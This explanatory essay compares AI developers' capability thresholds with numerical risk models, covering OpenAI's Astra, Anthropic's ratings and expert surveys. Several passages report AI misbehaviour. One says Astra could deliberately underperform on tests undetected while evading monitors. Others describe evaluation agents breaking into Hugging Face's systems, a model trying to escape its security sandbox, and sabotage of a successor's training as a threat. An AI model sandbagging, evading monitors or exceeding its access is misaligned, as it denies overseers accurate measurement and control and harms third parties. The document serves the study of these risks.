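On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

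OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and released it on 3 September with new safeguards. The company could learn what the model was capable of without waiting for a real attack.

It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools may later draw out more. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A model might also hide its abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

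A developer can deal with this by acting as soon as it cannot rule a capability out, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. This rule is cautious, but whether a capability can be ruled out is a judgement, and two companies with the same test results could judge differently.

Tests can also cause harm. Earlier in 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. A threshold that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

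### Why developers avoid likelihoods

The Frontier Model Forum says that frontier AI lacks the kind of failure record that nuclear engineers can use, so estimates of its risks are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from experts. AI developers also worry more than aircraft makers about deliberate misuse, which has no failure rate because it depends on an attacker's choices.

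Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) support risk thresholds, but in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* they call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They add that neither companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and which defences are weak.

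This shows that nobody can measure the likelihood, but people can still estimate it. A company that releases a model accepts some chance of harm whether or not it estimates that chance. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the help of the system it releases. Without an estimate, a company might accept a much larger increase without knowing it.

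### How good a guide is capability?

Capability is a better guide to risk below a threshold than above it. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, it adds no risk by that route, however many people would like to misuse it. If it can help, the risk also depends on who would misuse it and how well defences would hold, which is the objection Touzet and colleagues raise.

Two products can share a capability and differ in risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so Mythos would be much more useful to someone who wanted to attack a power grid. Both would get the same result under a capability threshold for the underlying model, and the difference in risk would appear only when the company assesses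 its safeguards.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model helps a novice make a weapon, but an older model from another company already gives the same help. The new model crosses the threshold if the baseline is a world without AI, even though it may add almost nothing to what the novice can do today. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold.

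The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if ten models in a row each added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each might look harmless compared with the one before, but together they would add half a percentage point.

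### Can companies choose the safeguards in advance?

The Frontier Model Forum calls the link between thresholds and safeguards an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches a certain capability, then the company applies certain protections. This keeps the company from paying for safeguards too early and makes it harder to decide shortly before launch that they are unnecessary.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied deployment to capability thresholds. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds for the existing safeguards to be appropriate, or if it had passed a threshold and the next set of required safeguards was in place. The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

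Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it cannot be highly specific in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold instead of relying on a fixed list. It separates these industry-wide recommendations from what it will do alone, because a company that paused while its rivals continued might leave the world less safe.

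OpenAI had a similar problem at the Critical level. Its 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards a Critical cyber model would need, but required the company to halt further development until it had done so. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than the current framework and promised to revise it.

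The threshold still led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. But OpenAI worked out many of the safeguards over a few weeks that summer, with a finished model in view, which is the situation an if-then rule is supposed to avoid.

Some of the advance commitments also depend on competitors. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the other company. The version of Google's framework that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed in 2025 says Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

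### Likelihood returns when companies judge their safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and that decision depends partly on the likelihood of harm. Under OpenAI's framework, the company evaluates how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, given its safeguards. An internal group of leaders then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

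Anthropic's recommendations also include a judgment about likelihood. For weapons that someone with basic technical training could make with a model's help, Anthropic says a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Google can relax its security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Google thus uses the record of other models as evidence of how likely harm is.

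None of these standards sets a maximum acceptable likelihood of harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 revision's safeguards at the High level leave it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI's evidence for Astra illustrates the difficulty of estimating the likelihood of severe harm. When tested with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of cases when its assigned task was very hard, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but it did not state how likely severe harm was.

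These figures help compare the two models, but a refusal rate doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including automated filters, account monitoring and limited access to the most advanced abilities, so the chance of a harmful attack should be much lower. To say how much lower, OpenAI would need to estimate how many people will try, how often the other defences fail and how much damage a successful attacker would do.

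### How Anthropic reaches "very low" without a matrix

Anthropic does publish risk levels in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. For example, a model might sabotage sensitive systems it can access, such as by secretly influencing how Anthropic trains the next model.

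Anthropic reaches such verbal ratings by argument, and each is a conclusion about the whole case. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, starts with a threat model and specific pathways to harm. It then considers evidence about how people use the model, what happened with earlier models, what the company saw during training, and whether the model can reason out of sight, keep secrets and act decisively. The February *Risk Report* (2026) organises its sabotage assessment as a series of claims, including one about what to expect of the model given experience with its predecessors and the incentives in its training, and another about what tests of its behaviour found.

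Anthropic also rates models by comparing them with earlier ones. When it assessed Opus 5, Anthropic referred back to Fable 5's rating and reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Comparison is sensible when nobody can measure absolute risk, but any error in the first rating carries over to later ones.

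Outsiders have difficulty checking the wording of risk ratings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Few readers could have spotted the mistake from the evidence, because no published band separates the two terms.

A matrix would have made part of this clearer by showing likelihood and severity separately. Anthropic is assessing a route to global catastrophe, which can never be rated Low on the Australian government's grid, so Anthropic's "very low" must largely mean "very unlikely". That could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

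### Does a capability threshold need a risk threshold?

Koessler and colleagues agree that companies should mainly use capability thresholds for decisions for now, but they object to how companies set them. A company that requires safeguards once a model can help novices, but not when it can only save experts an hour of research, must think the first risk is intolerable and the second is tolerable. OpenAI's High threshold for biology corresponds to a "significantly increased" likelihood of terrorist attacks. "Significantly" serves as a risk threshold here, but nobody has defined it.

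Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that companies first state how much risk is tolerable, then model the routes from capability to harm, and use that model to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. A matrix can express the tolerable limit if it has to be in words or bands, though Koessler and colleagues note that regulators very rarely use purely verbal limits.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a company decides a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that 20 groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI.

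| What the model can do | Each group's chance of success | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explain published science | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 percentage points |
| Solve problems in the laboratory | 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 percentage points |

The capability threshold belongs somewhere between the two rows. The same calculation shows how good the safeguards have to be. If they stop nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the added risk in the second row falls to about 0.02 points, well within the limit.

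The weakness is that the result depends heavily on how many groups are assumed to try. If 200 groups would try instead of 20, even the model that explains published science would add 0.2 points, twice the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate might reasonably keep its existing threshold.

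Even rough limits would help. Without a common limit, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, because hacking and biology tests have no shared unit. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and ask different people about different steps towards the harm.

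Choosing the limit is hard too. Koessler and colleagues report that the tolerable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company could defend almost any capability threshold by choosing which industry's limit to copy. This supports their view that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

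### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, since attackers might lack access to the model or society might improve its defences.

Companies now consider likelihood more openly. In 2025, OpenAI added its assessment of likelihood in deployment. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic said these reports would "quantify risk", although its system cards still give ratings in words rather than numbers.

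Koessler and colleagues asked for more than this. Both companies consider likelihood mainly when they judge a model and its safeguards, and neither has published a numerical limit on tolerable risk from which it derived its capability thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. These rules establish who makes the decision without defining how much risk is acceptable.

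In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that making one as rigorous for AI is difficult. British nuclear operators also have numerical benchmarks for their safety cases. Their regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

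## The case for numerical risk models in place of risk categories

British nuclear operators can compare a plant's risk with a numerical limit because engineers model the ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. A group of researchers, many of them at the organisation SaferAI, want AI developers to do the same. They think ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" are too vague for deciding whether a model is safe enough. They also think capability thresholds don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard has reduced it.

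### From a tolerable risk to a test score

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer first set a risk tolerance (their term for a risk threshold), for example a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. The developer then uses a risk model to translate that limit into two measurable indicators. A "key risk indicator" measures the danger, usually as the AI model's score on a test. A "key control indicator" measures the protection, for example as the number of times a month users get past the model's safeguards.

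The risk model uses the developer's risk limit and the benchmark score to calculate the minimum protection needed. In one hypothetical example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, requires a particular level of security to keep the risk within the limit. A developer that can't reach that level has to stop development until it can. In this framework the tolerable risk determines the capability thresholds, whereas Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds only to inform them.

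When a harm is hard to measure, the framework allows a developer to describe its severity as a scenario, but the developer must still put a number on its probability, as in the 10% limit for damage to critical infrastructure that METR lists. A limit such as "unlikely and severe" would not qualify. The framework keeps the ordinary risk register but does not call for a matrix.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerable level of risk, as they do in aviation, and that developers should publish their own limits until they do. They also want developers to finish most of the risk management work before the final training run. A company that discovers a week before launch that it needs better security has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its existing security is enough.

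### Scenarios, trees and networks

The framework depends on the risk model, which has to connect a test score to a loss in dollars or lives. Touzet and colleagues build such a model from a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario includes the source of danger, the conditions it needs, the sequence of events that follows, the points where a safeguard could stop those events and the resulting harm. Expert surveys that ask only for the chance of a catastrophe omit these details.

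An event tree works forwards from a single event, such as the release of an AI model that writes convincing phishing emails. It then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the emails, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path ends in an outcome, from no harm to a widespread power failure, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome.

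A fault tree works backwards from the harm and joins its causes with AND and OR. A power failure might require a slow response by the operator AND either a stolen password OR an unpatched flaw. Analysts look for the smallest combinations of causes that would be enough to cause the harm. Here there are two, and both include the slow response, so responding faster would block both, while better passwords would block only one.

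Either tree can mislead if the analyst treats linked events as independent. Suppose two defences each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both defences fail together 1% of the time. But if the same overworked team runs both, and the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail together 5% of the time. In a Bayesian network, analysts draw arrows between events that influence each other and assign a probability to each combination. The chance of a successful attack can then depend jointly on the AI model's abilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. Analysts can also update the network when new test results arrive.

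Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build into their frameworks, are not a substitute for risk modelling. A safety case needs only enough evidence to argue that a system is safe, so it does not have to trace every route to harm, and a persuasive argument can hide the routes that were missed. A risk model can be part of that evidence.

Numerical risk models would not be enough on their own. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet offer such guarantees for advanced AI, because a model's inner workings come from training rather than part-by-part design.

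### A pathway in four steps

Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack medium-sized factories, stop production and demand a ransom. Assessors expect 500 attempts a year. They estimate the chance of success at each of four steps, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get the model's help despite its safeguards | 10–40% |
| Break into the factory's network | 5–20% |
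| Reach the production systems before anyone notices | 20–50% |
| Lock those systems and the backups | 40–80% |

Multiplying the four low figures gives a 0.04% chance of success per attempt, or one successful attack every five years. The high figures give 3.2%, or 16 a year. If each successful attack costs between £1 million and £10 million, the expected loss is between £0.2 million and £160 million a year.

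That range is wider than it needs to be, because the assessors are unlikely to have erred as far as possible in the same direction on all five estimates. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median result is then about £6 million a year, and 90% of results fall between about £1 million and £29 million. The average is about £9 million, because a few very large results raise it.

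On the scales in the UK's National Risk Register, this risk would have a likelihood of "over 25%" within two years and an economic cost in the "millions of pounds". If the developer improved its safeguards so that criminals got the model's help only a quarter as often, the average loss would fall to just over £2 million a year, and a regulator could compare the £7 million saved with the cost of the safeguards. But the risk would stay in the same cell of the matrix, because the middle estimate would still be about one attack every two years, or a roughly 60% chance of an attack within two years, and each attack would still cost millions.

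The assessors can also use the calculation to decide what to study next. Knowing the exact damage per attack would narrow the result from a 25-fold range to a tenfold one, while knowing the exact chance of the last step would hardly narrow it. They should therefore collect data on the cost of past attacks before they pay for more tests of whether the AI model can lock a factory's systems.

The example counts every attack that uses the AI model, including attacks that would have succeeded anyway. To find out how much risk the AI model adds, assessors also need to estimate the risk without it.

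### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of an attack. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to successfully create and deploy malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts then looked at five Cybench exercises, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one its AI could solve.

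The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The estimated chance of success rose to 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve every task in Cybench.

Much of that spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth exercise, the three remaining experts in one group settled on 55–60%, and the two in the other settled on 33%. The first group thought that an AI able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles. Murray and colleagues recommend more direct tests, such as comparing how well people do with and without AI, because more puzzles would not resolve this disagreement.

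A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine complete risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the estimate without AI is:

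10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The researchers approached 43 experts to estimate how AI would change these figures, and nine took part. They covered only the ransomware model, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, sets out the procedure. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity, following a protocol meant to reduce overconfidence. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of security specialist. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model, with the following results:

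| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row covers a range of about 200-fold, which would span four of the five bands for economic cost in the UK register. This range probably understates the uncertainty, because the human experts expected much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row may now be the better guide.

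In two of the nine models, risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI of the time, which looks wrong. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowered the average regardless of any real effect of AI on crime.

The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the results can help set priorities.

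### Can language models replace the experts?

Nine experts for one scenario is few by the standards of nuclear risk assessment. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that a well-known assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Even an ordinary study with three rounds of questions takes three or four months, and a developer may release a new AI model in that time.

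Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested whether panels of language models could do the job. (Fritz is also a co-author of the nine-model study.) They hid some AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks and asked the panels to predict them from the remaining scores. The two leading models they used were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. But the panels' ranges were too narrow if read as confidence intervals, containing the true score in only 39–80% of cases.

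The panels also repeated both cyber studies and agreed with the human experts on most quantities. They disagreed most on open-ended counts, a weakness that also appeared in the ransomware model. In one case, Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasoning, traced a persistent gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it and ran the study again, which with people would have meant calling the experts back.

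This makes risk models much easier to update, but it is less clear that it makes them accurate. A predicted benchmark score can be compared with the real score, but there is no known answer against which to check an estimate of which criminal groups will take up ransomware because of AI. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence that such an estimate is accurate, since the experts may be wrong too.

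### Which risks to put into numbers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss where numerical estimates should apply. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the resulting memo, recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards chosen in advance for each tier. It advises developers to define the tiers by numerical estimates where they can, by scenarios of harm if the uncertainty is unacceptably large, and by capabilities only if scenarios also fail. The EU's Code of Practice, published a month later, instead put capabilities first.

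The memo permits a matrix if its categories correspond to numbers. Such a matrix displays the result of a risk model instead of replacing the model. In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might not be.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that a measurement error does not put a system near a boundary in the lower tier. The buffer should be larger when the measurements are poor and when the possible harm is worse. In the factory example, a regulator might put the boundary at £20 million a year. The average estimate of £9 million is below it, but the upper end of the range is £29 million, so a cautious regulator would use the higher tier.

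Numerical tiers would also let a developer compare safeguards, such as a $500,000 measure that blocks a tenth of misuse and a more expensive one that blocks half, and choose the cheapest combination that brings the risk down to the limit. The memo calls this a risk budget. A regulator that doubts developers' estimates could instead require particular safeguards regardless of cost.

The memo names cybersecurity as a domain that may suit this approach. Past attacks provide an established record for comparison, organisations already report incidents, and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones. Loss of control is harder to model because its possible outcomes vary so much. Damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all, so this approach would leave out cases such as the discriminatory hiring model.

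Even in cybersecurity, though, the ransomware estimate has a 200-fold range. The memo does not specify when a range is too wide, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions from that estimate about whether to use numerical tiers.

### False precision and hidden guesses

Numerical estimates can give a false impression of precision. "$103 million a year" looks like a measurement, but it comes from one language model playing the roles of five specialists. Readers would more easily recognise "moderate" as a judgment. Touzet and colleagues accept that numerical estimates are not necessarily more accurate than verbal ones, and warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight. A minister who sees the figure in a briefing may never see the range.

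Supporters of numbers reply that a verbal rating rests on the same guesses but doesn't state them. Someone who rates ransomware as "likely" and "major" must have some idea of how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how often they succeed. A risk model states these estimates, so critics can challenge each one, which they can't do with a rating of "likely". Murray and colleagues reached their figure of ten groups by starting with 700 ransomware affiliates and estimating what share are organised gangs, what share of those attack firms of the right size, and so on. One step assumes that 40% of the gangs both steal data and lock it, though the researchers admit that their sources are unclear on this. A critic who thinks the share is 80% can double the final figure.

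This is a good reply with respect to matrices, because a category can also be falsely precise. If the evidence supports a range that covers four of the five cost bands, an assessor who picks one band overstates what is known. The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues uses coarse bands for this reason, but even those are too narrow for a 200-fold range. An assessor could mark all four bands on the grid, but the risk would then have no single rating.

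This reply is weaker against people who would rather not estimate likelihood at all. Others can criticise a written guess about future criminals, but they may have no better estimate. Extreme cases are especially difficult to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very costly attacks could account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find it hard to judge such events by intuition.

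Numerical estimates have the advantage that they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues checked their estimate for ransomware attacks without AI by calculating the criminal income it implied. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million, which is reasonably close. However, this checks only the part of the risk model for which records exist. A developer deciding whether to release a new AI model needs to know how much harm it would add, and there are no records of that yet.

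## Can the likelihood of new AI harms be judged well enough to score?

Without records of the harm that new AI models add, any estimate of its likelihood depends on expert judgement. Supporters of scoring and supporters of capability thresholds first disagree about how good that judgement is.

Rough estimates can be enough for scoring. In the UK's National Risk Register, the top of most likelihood bands is five times the bottom, so an expert who says 8% when the true chance is 20% still picks the right band. But the typical error has to be smaller than the differences between the risks being compared. Different groups of experts also have to choose roughly the same bands, or the rating depends on which group was asked.

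Supporters of capability thresholds have to believe that test results mislead decision-makers less than likelihood estimates do. OpenAI and Anthropic judge likelihood when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so these supporters can't easily claim that nobody can judge it. People who build numerical risk models believe that experts can estimate the steps towards a harm better than the harm as a whole.

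### How the MIT survey worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a large attempt to collect such judgements. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They invited 826 people, who were either listed in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals or nominated by participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents nominated themselves through a public form or were approached through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

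Of the panel members who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The panel therefore included few people with inside knowledge of the most capable models or of the people who might use them in attacks. Koessler and colleagues consider both kinds of knowledge necessary for a good estimate.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

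For each of 24 risks, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely each level was in 2025–2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
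| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the survey data, experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe one. A catastrophe could therefore be a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or the global collapse of democracy. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some estimates already put current damage above that figure. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss fits none of the levels.

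Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What the experts expected

The five risks with the highest average severity were:

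| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

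Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and five had a chance above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

These averages would do little to help rank the risks on a matrix. All 24 are between 5% and 25%, which is a single band on the UK's likelihood scale, so an official who placed each risk by its chance of catastrophe would put them all in the same cell. The risks would stay there after mitigations, even though the experts thought mitigations would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from the worst ones.

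The averages are also hard to combine. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers warn against combining the averages this way because the outcomes are probably correlated. They did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, though asking would have been a useful check. An expert who gave 10% to each of many risks but only 20% to "any AI catastrophe" would have had to explain how the risks overlap.

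### Whose likelihood is on the axis?

MIT also charts the results by severity and likelihood. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* labels the likelihood axis "likelihood of significant harm". MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this axis shows the sum of the points for the substantial, severe and catastrophic levels, while the severity axis shows the average level.

This likelihood covers a range of events, from a single death to the end of humanity. In the UK register, by contrast, a risk's likelihood and severity ratings both apply to the same written scenario.

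The chart's two axes also come from the same 100 points, which makes rare disasters hard to spot. A risk with 95 points on negligible and 5 on catastrophic would have an average severity of 1.2 and a 5% likelihood of significant harm. It would appear near the bottom-left corner, among the least worrying risks, despite a 5% chance of catastrophe.

A conventional matrix has a different problem, because someone has to reduce the whole distribution to one cell. Suppose an expert gives a risk 10 points for negligible harm, 30 for minor, 36 for substantial, 20 for severe and 4 for catastrophic. With the survey's severity levels and the UK's likelihood bands, the cell depends on the rule for choosing it:

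| Rule | Severity | Chance | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the most probable level | Substantial | 36% | Over 25% |
| Use "severe or worse" | Severe | 24% | 5–25% |
| Use the worst level | Catastrophic | 4% | 1–5% |

On MIT's chart, the same risk would appear at an average severity of 2.78 and a likelihood of 60%.

Each rule can be reasonable. A company planning its budget may care most about the most probable level of harm, and a national emergency planner about the worst. But two assessors with the same beliefs could choose different cells if they used different rules, and a reader might think they disagreed about the risk. Organisations can avoid this by agreeing on the rule, or on a fixed scenario, before anyone rates a risk.

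People already summarise the survey in different ways. The headline finding of 18 risks uses the average chance of catastrophe, and MIT's chart uses the chance of substantial harm or worse. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the median chance of severe or catastrophic harm.

### How far the experts differed

The experts' typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm. They disagreed most about the extremes, and differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and AI systems pursuing their own goals. On the last of these, one expert thought catastrophe quite likely without new measures, and expected models by 2030 to finish engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Another doubted that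 AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals.

The published intervals make the panel look more united than it was. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's average was 21.5%, and the interval of 16.9–26.4% shows the uncertainty in that average. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in that area rated it, an interval this wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, larger than the average itself. A panel in which three-quarters of the experts said 7% and a quarter said 65% would have about the same average and spread, even though no expert on it gave an answer close to 21.5%.

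Better evidence about AI would not remove all of this disagreement, because experts also understood "harm" differently. One treated $20 billion a year in scam losses as catastrophic, apparently because they add up to $100 billion over five years. Another, rating exposure to toxic content, thought a catastrophe would require an event like widespread institutional collapse. The same difficulty, whether to add up continuing losses or look for a single event, affects the chronic risks that the UK government keeps off its matrix.

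Experts also had to decide how much harm to attribute to a risk. One gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment, some of which the survey lists as separate risks. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI, giving the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Without the formula, these patients might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, so the formula could be responsible for dozens of deaths a year or far fewer, depending on the comparison.

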